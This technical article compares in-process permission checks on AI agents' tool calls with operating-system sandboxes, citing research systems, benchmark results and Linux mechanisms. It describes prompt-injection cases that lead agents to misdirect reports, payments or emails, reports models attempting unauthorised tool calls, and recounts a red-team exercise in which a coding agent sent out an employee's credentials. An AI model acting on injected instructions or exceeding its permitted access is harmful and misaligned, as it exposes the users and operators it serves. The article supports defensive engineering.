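# The limits of checking AI agents' tool permissions inside the application

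## How an agent's tool call runs and where permission is checked

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop and acts on what the model writes. The model only produces text, so the program acts by calling tools, which are functions or other programs that search a database, edit a file or send a message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models.

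Models make mistakes, and hostile text in an email or a web page can steer them, so developers attach permissions to tools. For example, one tool may write only in a certain folder, and another may contact only a certain server. Many agents enforce these rules with an entry-point check, a test that the application runs just before the tool function starts. This is the usual form of application-level mediation, which means enforcing permissions in the agent's own software, above the operating system. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied open-source agents such as OpenClaw and found that tool execution, memory management and file access often share one application-level trust domain, with no separate mechanism beneath them that reliably enforces the policy. How much an entry-point check can guarantee in such a design depends on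 what happens between the model's request and its effect.

### From model output to outside effect

According to *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own." It emits a structured request, and other code carries it out. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes that code as a regular, deterministic program, which makes it a natural place for a rule. Suppose a help-desk agent's model produces a request to save a note about a complaint. The request passes through eight stages.

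1. The model outputs a tool call. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, the call has an identifier, a tool name and an input object. Here the name is `save_note`, and the input holds a file path and the text of the note.
2. A parser in the application extracts those fields and turns them into ordinary Python values.
3. A dispatcher looks the name up in a table and finds the function that the developer registered under it.
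4. The entry-point check compares the request with the rules and allows or refuses it.
5. If the check allows the call, the tool function starts, with the model's arguments as its inputs.
6. The function hands part of the work to an imported library. That library may import others in turn. A library that a tool uses only in this indirect way is a transitive dependency.
7. Somewhere in this code, a system call asks the operating system's kernel to open a file or a network connection.
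8. The kernel performs the operation, and the outside effect occurs: bytes reach the disk or leave the machine.

The application then returns the function's result to the model, labelled with the call's identifier, and the loop starts again. One model response can contain several tool calls. A turn is one pass through this loop, from the model's calls to the return of their results.

Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and a few other tools on its own servers, and these tools have usually finished before the application receives the response. The developer can switch them on or off but has no stage 4 in which to examine each call. The eight stages describe functions that the developer wrote and the application runs, which Anthropic reports account for the vast majority of tool use.

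### The check in code

A minimal entry-point check in Python looks like this:

```python
def call_tool(name, args, user, session):
    if not allowed(name, args, user, session):   # entry-point check
        return {"is_error": True, "content": "Permission denied"}
    result = TOOLS[name](**args)                 # the tool runs here
    return {"is_error": False, "content": result}

def allowed(name, args, user, session):
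    if name == "save_note":
        path = Path(args["path"]).resolve()
        return (user in NOTE_WRITERS
                and not session.read_only
                and path.is_relative_to("/notes"))
    return False                                 # no rule, no permission

def save_note(path, text):
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        f.write(text)
```

The function `allowed` receives the tool's name, its arguments, the user the agent is acting for, and the state of the session. With these it can let one employee save notes and refuse another, or refuse all writing in a session marked read-only. The call to `resolve` first converts the path to its full form, so a path that starts in `/notes` but leads outside the folder fails the test. A production system could supply more information. Surapani and colleagues list the chain of people and agents behind the request, the scope of what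 the user delegated, and the provenance of the content that prompted the action.

The permission check is over by the line marked "the tool runs here", because `allowed` has already returned its answer. Python then enters `save_note`, and `call_tool` regains control only when that function returns or fails. It gets back a return value or an error message, but no record of what happened in between. In this example, only two lines run after the check, and anyone can read them. A tool that builds a PDF or uses a cloud service may run many thousands of lines at that point, most of them written by people the application's developer doesn't know.

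### Processes, system calls and ambient authority

A process is a running program together with the resources the operating system has given it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) defines it partly as an isolated address space with a security principal. The address space is the memory that the process's code can read and write, and the security principal is an identity to which the system attaches permissions.

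*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes a simple way to isolate programs in memory. A hardware register holds a starting address and a length, and the hardware checks every memory reference by the running program against that range and blocks any that fall outside it. Only a privileged supervisor program can change the register, so an ordinary program cannot widen its own range. Modern machines isolate programs with virtual memory, which is more flexible. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a script that runs several programs one after another. None of these programs can read another's memory, and they exchange results only through explicit channels such as pipes and temporary files.

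That protection does not apply between parts of the same process. Functions in a process share its address space, and when a Python program imports a library in the ordinary way, the library's code and data are loaded into that space too. No hardware boundary separates `allowed` from `save_note`, or either function from a library the program imports indirectly.

Code in a process can compute anything in its own memory, but on an ordinary system it has to go through the kernel to reach the disk or the network. Steinder and Franke call the system call the only legal crossing between a user program and the kernel. A single system call, `write`, can send bytes to a file, a network connection or another process, as Adam and colleagues point out. Outside effects therefore pass through the kernel, but the kernel handles them as paths, addresses and bytes, not as operations on a "note" or a "ticket".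 The entry-point check can work in those terms, but it does not observe the system calls.

The kernel usually decides whether to permit an operation based on the account the process runs under, regardless of which function inside the process made the request. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for power that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Their standard example is opening a file on Unix, where the calling code presents no credential and the request succeeds or fails according to who is running the program. For an agent, ambient authority is the power that code has merely by running in the process, without anyone having granted it for the task. An API key in the process's environment, the set of named values that a process receives when it starts, fits the definition a little loosely, because code must still select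 the key and present it. But any code in the process can do this, so the practical result is much the same.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts a well-known failure of ambient authority at the timesharing company Tymshare. The operators had given a compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

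Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and had no way to specify which authority a given write should use. A confused deputy is a program that someone has tricked into misusing its authority in this way. Adding rules was of limited help. A check for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and the last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

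An agent is the same kind of deputy, because it holds the operator's credentials and processes text from people who have none. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in a document or message steer the model. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a variant of the confused deputy because the agent acts on untrusted content with the authority of the person it serves.

### A running example

The test case is the help-desk agent, a single Python process with one API key in its environment and three tools. `read_ticket` fetches a customer's message from a store on the same machine. `save_note` writes a note for the staff. `post_report` sends a summary to a reporting service and uses the API key to identify itself. A wrapper like the one above runs before each tool.

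| Tool | Rule | What the entry-point check can compare |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | May read customer text from the ticket store | The ticket number |
| `save_note` | May write only under `/notes` | The file path |
| `save_note` | May not use the network | No argument corresponds to this rule |
| `post_report` | May send only to one approved host | The destination host |

This set-up is ordinary. The customer's text is untrusted because anyone can open a ticket. The key is valuable, and only `post_report` needs it, but it is in the environment of the process that runs all three tools.

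### What a permission check has to satisfy

Computer security had a standard for such checks half a century before agents existed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The threat was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs for the machine. The study's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference by any program to any other program, data or device with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three conditions on it:

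1. It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two conditions themselves.
2. It must be tamper-proof. A check that other code can alter offers no assurance.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold.

Anderson's own example shows that meeting one of the conditions can mean failing another. On a Honeywell computer of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But the operating system did much of its work with that confinement suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. Moving the operating system inside the trusted boundary, as part of the monitor, would meet that condition, but the monitor would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000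 instructions, far too many to verify.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the first condition its usual name, complete mediation. It requires a check on every access to every object, by every route, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Their principle of least privilege holds that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They offered these principles as warnings of potential trouble, so designers should investigate any violation. An agent that falls short of complete mediation is therefore not necessarily insecure, but someone has to find out what the shortfall allows.

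Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to agents by requiring an authorisation decision at every tool invocation. This is stricter than giving an agent a broad credential at the start and trusting it afterwards. But Saltzer and Schroeder's standard applies to every access, and one tool call can make many. The two standards are equivalent only if each tool call makes exactly the accesses that its name and arguments describe. Whether a check at the entry point is always invoked, in Anderson's sense, therefore depends on whether approved tool code does only what the check covered. Tools in a session also share state that they can read and change, such as the model's context, cached credentials and objects in memory. One tool may affect another through this state without passing through stage 4, so whether individually approved calls are safe together in one turn depends on the same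 condition. The tamper-proof condition depends on whether the check can be protected from code in the same process. The size condition does too, because any code that can alter the check counts as part of it.

Anderson accepted that a check inside an application could work in some cases. A database query system could enforce security on an ordinary commercial machine of 1972 if the check covered every reference to the data and users could only run queries, not write their own programs. The main remaining risk was a trap door planted in the query system or the software beneath it, so everyone who worked on either had to be cleared and highly reliable. A model that can act only by naming one of three tools is much like a user of that query system. But the libraries beneath those tools are general-purpose programs, and few agent developers could say who wrote them all.

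## The case for checking permission at the tool call

Engineers who place the permission check at the tool call assume that someone will eventually fool the model. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, argues that the damage then depends on the agent's authority. An injected instruction can make an agent leak documents only if the agent has an external communication tool. By checking each tool call, the application can limit how much authority a fooled model can use.

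*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks permission at the tool call and gives two reasons for checking there. It argues that all of an agent's external effects occur through tool calls. It also points out that a rule can test a tool call's name and typed arguments, while the model's reasoning is free text.

### Two calls, one connection

The help-desk agent's `post_report` tool shows why the arguments matter. Suppose the reporting service hosts a workspace for each of its clients and accepts reports for any of them, and the tool takes the workspace's name as an argument. An employee asks the agent to file a summary of ticket 4127 in the company's own workspace. The model might produce either of these calls:

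```python
post_report(host="reports.example.com", workspace="our-helpdesk",
            text="Summary of ticket 4127 ...")

post_report(host="reports.example.com", workspace="someone-else",
            text="Summary of ticket 4127 ...")
```

The first call does what the employee asked. The second, possibly prompted by a sentence hidden in the customer's message, puts the summary where an outsider can read it. Both connect to the same address and port, from the same process and with the same API key. A library in the process normally encrypts the request before it reaches the kernel, so the workspace's name can't be read there. A firewall that permits the first connection therefore also permits the second. The entry-point check has the workspace's name in plain text, along with the user and the task.

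*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes within-tool hijacking, in which an attacker keeps the intended tool but changes a sensitive argument. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an injected tool output proposes paying the same amount to a different account. A check on tool names or a limit on the amount would allow both payments. To tell them apart, a check must establish whether the account number came from the bill the user pointed to.

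The service that receives the call often lacks this information too. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must summarise one engineering project's issues with a credential that can read many projects. The issue tracker treats a read of any of those projects as valid. Only software that knows the assignment can tell which reads are part of it.

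### How a rule decides

This rule, in a notation close to Progent's, separates the two calls in the example:

```
allow post_report when {
    host == "reports.example.com" and workspace == "our-helpdesk"
}
```

When a call arrives, Progent checks its actual values against the conditions of each rule for that tool, taking the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome, and if none holds, Progent blocks the call. For the first `post_report` call, both comparisons are true, so Progent allows it. For the second, the workspace comparison is false and no other rule applies, so Progent blocks the call before the tool starts. The model gets an error message explaining the refusal and can continue with the rest of the task.

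The permission check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. People in this field call such a policy deterministic.

Writing the rules is harder than applying them. A fixed set may be enough for a help desk, but a general assistant needs different permissions for each task and may not know them all at the start. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs only to find that email. It then reads that it should summarise recent mail and post the summary to the chat service Slack, which requires more tools. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Alice's list and this hostile instruction both reach the agent as text in a tool's result, though only the list is a legitimate reason to grant more permissions.

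Progent has a language model write the initial policy from the user's request and propose changes as the task proceeds. Before a change takes effect, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, compares the calls that the old and new policies would allow. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval, so a fooled model that proposes permission to email the stranger cannot grant it unnoticed.

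Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that no part of a policy may derive from model output, even indirectly or in advance, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule that governs it. This objection is weaker against Progent's initial policy, which the model writes before it has read anything an attacker could have planted, but it applies fully to later expansions that nobody reviews. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes the same risk in policy updates, and adds that people also make mistakes when they write policies by hand. A deterministic check will enforce a policy's mistakes whether a model or a person made them.

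### Progent's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a prompt injection benchmark that covers banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. It plants hostile instructions in the data that tools return, then measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's. Shi and colleagues used gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both to run the agent and to write the policies. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. The initial policy alone cut this to 2.5%. Adding policy updates cut it to 1.0%, even though the experimenters had every expansion approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. The reviewer had few decisions to make, because only 6% of updates were expansions. The agent completed about as many user tasks as it did without the defence.

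One of the comparisons directly supports checking a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. An earlier defence uses a model to pick the tools a task needs and removes the rest. It let more attacks through than Progent, and agents using it completed fewer tasks, because a filter that ignores arguments must either block a tool altogether or allow every use of it.

On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the researchers eliminated them all with hand-written rules. ToolFence, like Progent, checks argument values before each call. In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero with a newer model, Qwen3-max, while the task completion rate fell by 2.0 percentage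 points.

These large effects show how well a policy can separate the calls a task needs from the calls an attacker wants. In Progent's threat model, the attacker controls the data that tools return. The tools' own code is not tested, so an attack success rate of zero doesn't show what an approved tool does once it is running.

### What common frameworks check by default

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a library that supplies the loop and the dispatcher. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three frameworks to see whether they check the model's argument values before a tool runs. All three limit which tools the model can name, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. By default, none of them checks whether a call's argument values are authorised and refuses the call if they aren't.

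| Project | What it checks by default | What it does not check |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool's name and, in common cases, the form of the input | Whether the values are authorised |
| LlamaIndex | Whether the named tool exists | Whether the values are authorised |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A fixed list of actions and the scope of the API key | Whether this amount, customer or redirect address is authorised |

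The audit covers only the default paths of specific versions. A developer can add a human approval step to LangChain, for example, and Stripe's servers may apply checks that the public code does not show. But a developer who adds a payment tool and relies on the defaults has in effect let the model's output determine who gets paid.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a simulated merchant system and a fixed model output that asked to change the account receiving the merchant's payouts. LangChain's normal dispatch made the change. A control called ScopeGate refused the identical call because the new account was not in the operator's list of verified accounts. ScopeGate tests each call in a fixed order:

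1. The operator's policy must include the tool.
2. Each restricted argument must have a value on its approved list.
3. A payment must be a finite number within a ceiling.
4. An action that must not happen twice needs a unique key from a trusted source.
5. ScopeGate denies anything that fails a test or causes an error.

None of 48 prepared attempts to bypass ScopeGate succeeded, and none of the 29 unauthorised calls that an attacking model made over 40 rounds got through, even though it was told why each call was refused. The prepared attempts had exposed a fault in an earlier version, which let an amount that was not a valid number pass the ceiling test. This is one researcher's test suite, and Mellafe Zuvic presents the results as specific to that suite and that attacker. The audit is more useful because anyone can compare it with the source code.

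The missing check matters because models attempt unauthorised calls. In a companion test of 27 models, the cheaper models that a company might choose for high-volume work attempted the unauthorised action in about 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the leading models.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Some permissions depend on what the agent has already done. A user may want a report sent only once, or only to an address that came from the company directory. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such rules. Its core is written in Lean, a programming language in which developers can also write computer-checked proofs about their programs.

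In their main example, an agent has to extract the public fields of a private report and send them once to Alice. The model does not copy the text or the address into its call. It refers to each stored result by a handle, and Agenra looks up the actual value and its origin. Before the mail tool runs, the Lean core checks four things:

- The text has a public classification.
- The text came from the tool that removes the private fields.
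- The recipient matches the address from the directory.
- A permitted send remains.

The core then deducts the send from the quota before Python calls the mail tool. A failed send still counts, so an injected instruction to "try again" can't cause more attempts than the quota allows.

Limits of this kind make policies harder to change safely, because widening one permission can block calls that used to work. Suppose a task may delete A once and B once, and the monitor checks the permission for B first. If a developer widens that permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up. The agent then cannot delete B, but it can delete A a second time, which the original policy forbade. Agenra can certify that a policy change preserves the call sequences that worked before. In a test on 51 changes that the researchers had written, it certified all 21 that preserved those sequences and none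 of the other 30.

Agenra comes closest of these systems to meeting Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the check completely, at least for the component that makes the decision. The proofs rely on the surrounding Python code to translate the policy, map the handles and call the tool correctly, but they do not verify that code. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues also state that their boundary inside Python does not isolate arbitrary Python code.

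### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released an open-source toolkit for this kind of check in spring 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, before a tool runs, the toolkit checks whether the agent is allowed to "invoke this tool, with these arguments, at this time." It attaches to extension points that frameworks already have, such as LangChain's callback handlers and the middleware pipeline in Microsoft's own Agent Framework, which runs code between the model's request and the tool. Mellafe Zuvic found that a callback's return value does not stop a call in LangChain, so an adapter that uses callbacks needs another way to block the call.

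Microsoft reports that 99% of decisions take less than 0.1 milliseconds. According to its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, this figure covers only the evaluation of the rules. That is the whole overhead for a single agent in a single process, but messages between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds, including identity checks and network delays. The check is fast partly because it is a function call within one process. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) advertises that the toolkit needs "no sidecars, no proxies", meaning no separate helper process, and places it "in the same process" as the agent.

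The toolkit's best-known result comes from red-team testing reported in its README, *Agent Governance Toolkit*. Agents that had only written instructions to follow the rules violated policy 26.67% of the time, compared with 0.00% for agents under the toolkit, meaning that no forbidden action got past the check. The test used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate. Microsoft describes the 26.67% as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 of the 45.

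A deterministic engine blocks every call that a rule forbids, so the zero failures mainly show that the rules covered these particular attacks. Even if the 45 prompts were a random sample of all attacks, zero failures would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. The comparison does give good reason to prefer an enforced rule to a written request. But it counts only policy violations, so it would miss an approved tool doing something unexpected. Microsoft's page on limitations says the toolkit's audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but does not verify the result in the outside world.

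On the same page, Microsoft openly classifies the toolkit as "application-layer middleware" and says that it is not isolation by the operating system or hardware. Another page of its documentation states that "the enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter". The security vendor Runtime Guard quotes a third passage from the documentation: "The policy engine and agents run in the same process". *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a Microsoft blog post (mosiddi, 2026), describes how teams that want separation can run the policy engine in its own container beside the agent.

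If a developer installs the toolkit but loads no policies, it allows every action, and the dashboard may still show the agent as governed. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies any action not covered by an explicit rule, as Progent does by default.

### What the check guarantees and what it assumes

*If Agents Were Angels* describes out-of-band policy enforcement (OBPE), which still checks permission at the tool call but moves the check into a proxy, a separate program between the agent and the service. The proxy holds the service's credential. It can narrow a request before forwarding it and remove records or fields from the reply before the model reads them. Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking work and support requests. Protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden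 action went through, in 57.6% of the main trials without OBPE and 0.2% with it. The restrictions also reduced the share of requests that agents fulfilled, from 79.1% to 60.9%.

*Metis* (Yu, 2026) keeps the check inside the agent's own runtime. If the model issues several calls together, Metis resolves every pending permission question before the first approved call starts, so no call takes effect while the user is still reading another request. Yu assumes that each tool declares its permission needs correctly and claims no protection from a malicious tool that lies about them. The paper also lists "absence of hidden side effects" among the properties it does not establish.

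Millstone and colleagues state different limits because their check is in a different place. They assume that every relevant call passes through the proxy and that the service carries out the request as the proxy interpreted it. They exclude supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software before its users install it, and routes that bypass the proxy. Hidden behaviour in a tool's code is therefore a gap in both designs, as a false declaration in Metis and a path around the boundary in OBPE. However, OBPE keeps the service's credential away from such code, which a check in the same process does not do by itself.

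The other systems make similar assumptions:

| System | Where the check runs | What it assumes about tools |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | In the agent's program or in a proxy | All external effects occur through tool calls |
| ScopeGate | In the application, as tested | The attacker controls text and cannot modify tools |
| Agenra | In a compiled core that Python calls | Tools perform only their declared effects |
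| Metis | In the agent's runtime | Tools declare their permission needs correctly |
| OBPE | In a proxy outside the agent | Every relevant call passes through the proxy |

If the dispatcher sends every call through a check inside the application, and nothing alters the check or its policy, a tool starts with given arguments only if the policy allows them for that tool, user and session at that moment. This guarantee holds even if an attacker has completely taken over the model, and no rule about sockets or files can replace it.

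The guarantee is about which tools start, and the developer cares about what they do. Let D(t, v) be the set of effects that the policy's author expects from tool t with arguments v, and let E(t, v) be the set of effects that actually occur. A careful author allows the call only if everything in D(t, v) is acceptable. It follows that everything in E(t, v) is acceptable if

E(t, v) ⊆ D(t, v),

which means that the tool does nothing beyond what the author expected. The check does not test this condition, because it finishes before any of the effects in E(t, v) occur.

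In the help-desk agent, the rule for `post_report` checks the host and the workspace, and it relies on the condition only to ensure that the tool uses those values and does nothing else. The rule that `save_note` must not use the network relies on the condition more heavily, because no argument corresponds to it. The author allows the call because they believe a function for writing notes has no reason to open a connection, and the entry-point check has no other basis for enforcing the rule.

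## The case for enforcing permission outside the process

The rule that `save_note` may not use the network is one of the easiest to enforce from outside the process. The tool's code can reach the network only through system calls, so if the kernel blocks those calls, the rule holds whatever the code does. Engineers who favour this approach want a limit that applies to every library the tool uses and every program it starts, including code that nobody on the team has read.

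NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* argues for enforcing permissions outside the process for coding agents, which write and run programs. A tool call can start another program, called a subprocess. The application can inspect the call and its arguments beforehand, but "once control passes to a subprocess, the application has no visibility" into what happens next. NVIDIA adds that attackers commonly get past a list of permitted tools by using an approved tool to call a restricted one. An operating-system limit covers every process in the sandbox, however it started. The same reasoning applies to a library inside the process, because the application's check finishes before the library runs.

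A process sandbox works from outside a process's code to limit its access to files, the network and system calls. NVIDIA says the sandbox must block writes outside the agent's working folder, writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are, and network connections to unknown destinations. Configuration files matter because they can contain commands that the agent later runs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA expects these limits to make lists of forbidden commands redundant, though still useful if the sandbox is misconfigured.

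The entry-point check is enough only if the tool's actual effects, E(t, v), stay within those the policy's author expected, D(t, v). Let S be the set of file and network effects that the sandbox permits to the process running tool t. If the kernel works correctly, every file and network effect in E(t, v) belongs to S, even if the tool's code is faulty or malicious. The developer can then review S, which might be two folders and one host, instead of the code. However, S is coarse. For `post_report`, it includes sending a report to any workspace on the approved host, although the policy's author expected only one.

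Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reaches the same conclusion from experience with human approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before each write, shell command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic later added a classifier model that automatically approves safer commands, but about 17% of the agent's overeager actions get past it.

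In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Safeguards that look for departures from the user's intent had nothing to detect, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the upload.

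Claude Code is a good example for this argument because it can run shell commands. A shell command can be a whole program, and an entry-point check can't determine everything that program will do. A call to `save_note` contains far less to check, since it takes a path and some text.

### How Linux limits a process

Linux has several mechanisms for this, and most sandboxes combine them. The first is seccomp. A process, or the program that launches it, gives the kernel a small filter program. The kernel runs the filter before carrying out each system call, and the filter returns a verdict such as "allow" or "refuse". The process can't remove the filter, and any program it starts inherits it. Seccomp works well for refusing whole kinds of operation, such as loading code into the kernel. But the filter receives only the call's number and argument values. When a program opens a file, the argument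 is the memory address where the path is stored, and the filter can't read the memory at that address to check whether the path is in `/notes`.

Landlock can restrict file access by path. The process specifies which kinds of access the kernel should control and which exceptions to allow, such as writing under `/notes`, then applies the restrictions to itself. From then on, the kernel refuses any controlled access that no exception permits. It checks the file that the path leads to, so a link inside `/notes` that points elsewhere doesn't get around the rule. Child processes inherit the restrictions and can tighten but not loosen them.

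Newer versions of Landlock can also restrict which TCP ports a process connects to. TCP is the protocol for most web traffic. A port rule can permit port 443, the usual one for encrypted web traffic, but it can't limit the process to one host. Wang and Zheng (2026) also point out in *Sandlock* that Landlock doesn't cover UDP, the protocol most name lookups use.

A network namespace gives a process its own network interfaces and routes. A new namespace contains only a loopback interface, so programs inside it can connect to each other but have no route to anything outside.

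An egress proxy, which controls data leaving a process or machine over the network, can give a sandboxed tool access to the one host it needs. The proxy runs outside the sandbox. The process sends it a hostname, and the proxy makes the connection if that host is on the approved list. This is reliable only when the process has no other route to the network, so developers usually pair the proxy with a namespace or a firewall.

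The code editor Zed uses a proxy to limit its agent's terminal commands to approved hosts. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, programs that ignore the proxy settings, such as SSH, may not work even when the user has approved the host. This is inconvenient but safe. An ordinary proxy can identify the host a process is connecting to, but it can't read the rest of the request if the traffic is encrypted.

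The help-desk agent's rules translate as follows:

| Rule | Limit outside the process | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` may read the ticket store | Landlock read rule for the store's folder | Which ticket this employee may see |
| `save_note` may write only under `/notes` | Landlock write rule for `/notes` | Whether the note belongs to this ticket |
| `save_note` may not use the network | Network namespace with no outside route | Nothing |
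| `post_report` may send only to one host | Egress proxy with one approved host | Which workspace receives the report |

### One forbidden connection

These limits apply to a process, and the help-desk agent runs all three tools in one. `post_report` needs the network, so a single sandbox around the whole agent would have to give `save_note` the network too. To enforce different rules, the developer has to run `save_note` as a separate program, pass it the path and text, and leave the API key out of its environment. The policy for that program might be:

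```
process for save_note
    read:     /usr, /lib     # Python and its libraries
    write:    /notes
    connect:  nothing
```

Suppose the tool formats notes with a library that reports usage statistics to its maker, and the developer has never noticed. This time the sandbox uses seccomp and Landlock, without a separate network namespace.

1. The entry-point check approves the call, and `save_note` asks the library to format the note.
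2. The library asks an HTTP client, which it imports, to send the statistics to a fixed numerical address. If it used a host name, the client would first have to look up the address, and a seccomp filter that refuses UDP would usually stop it there.
3. The client creates a TCP socket, the kernel's object for a connection. The policy allows this, because nothing can leave through an unconnected socket.
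4. The client calls `connect` with the address and port 443. The system's C library places the call's number and arguments in processor registers and transfers control to the kernel.
5. The kernel runs the seccomp filter, which allows `connect` because it can't read the address.
6. The kernel applies the Landlock rules before it contacts the other machine. No rule permits port 443, so it returns a "permission denied" error.
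7. Python turns the error into an exception. The library may ignore it, or the exception may stop the tool.

No packet leaves the machine. The kernel's check doesn't depend on which library made the request or on the tool's name, `save_note`. If the library had started another program to send the statistics, that program would have inherited the same rules and failed at step 6. A library that doesn't handle the refusal may crash before saving the note, but the developer then finds out that it was trying to send statistics.

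### Sandlock's fixed rules and supervisor

Port rules are too coarse for `post_report`, which may contact only one host. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock, a sandbox for the code that agents run on developers' machines, divides rules by when they can be decided. If a rule can be decided before the program starts, such as which folders it may read, Sandlock compiles the rule into Landlock or seccomp, and the kernel enforces it on its own. If a rule depends on a value that appears only at run time, such as the destination of a connection, seccomp pauses the system call while a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox, decides whether to allow it. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

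The supervisor has to avoid a race between checking the destination address and using it. The address is in the sandboxed program's memory. If the supervisor approved it and told the kernel to proceed, the kernel would read the memory again, and another thread of the program might have changed the address by then. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, on a duplicate of the program's socket. Sandlock also looks up each approved host name once, at the start, and keeps the result, so later changes to the name's DNS records can't redirect the program.

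Sandlock can apply finer rules to web requests by sending them through a local proxy that reads the method, host and path. For encrypted requests, the developer must make the program trust a certificate from the sandbox so that the proxy can decrypt them. A rule could then distinguish the company's workspace from a stranger's if the workspace's name appears in the web address, which the firewall in the earlier example could not do. The drawback is that the proxy reads all the tool's encrypted traffic.

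The application can also tighten the limits while a program runs, or set different limits for successive stages of a task. For instance, it can remove network access once a package has finished installing and its tests begin. Wang and Zheng warn that matching a command's name can help signal when to make such a change but can't reliably block hostile code, which can rename or rewrite a program.

Sandlock needs no administrator rights, but it requires Linux 6.12 or later for the Landlock features it uses. On an older kernel it will not run, even with weaker rules.

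Sandlock's main advantage over containers is speed. It adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time, bringing the total to about 6. Wang and Zheng list about 300 milliseconds for rootless Docker, which runs containers without administrator rights. Their own benchmark used ordinary Docker, which took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a user would notice the difference.

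The fixed rules barely slow a program once it is running. The Redis database ran at its normal speed under Sandlock, within measurement noise, and at about 76% of that speed under Docker. Decisions by the supervisor add more delay, raising the time for a short message and reply from 20 microseconds to 55, but this is still tiny compared with a model call, which takes a tenth of a second or more.

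The evidence on security is more limited. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders, and all ten had the result the policy required. These checks confirm that the rules work as written, but none tested whether a determined attacker could break out. Sandlock's protection also depends on the host's kernel, its own supervisor and the agent's runtime being trustworthy. For hostile customers who share one machine, its developers recommend a stronger design, the microVM.

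### Giving the code a different kernel

Code sandboxed with seccomp or Landlock still calls the host's kernel, where a single exploitable bug could let that code bypass every rule. Containers have the same weakness. A container packages a program with its own file system, usually places the program in several namespaces and limits its resources, but the program still calls the host's kernel.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of the sandboxed code's system calls itself and asks the host for only a limited set of operations. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host.

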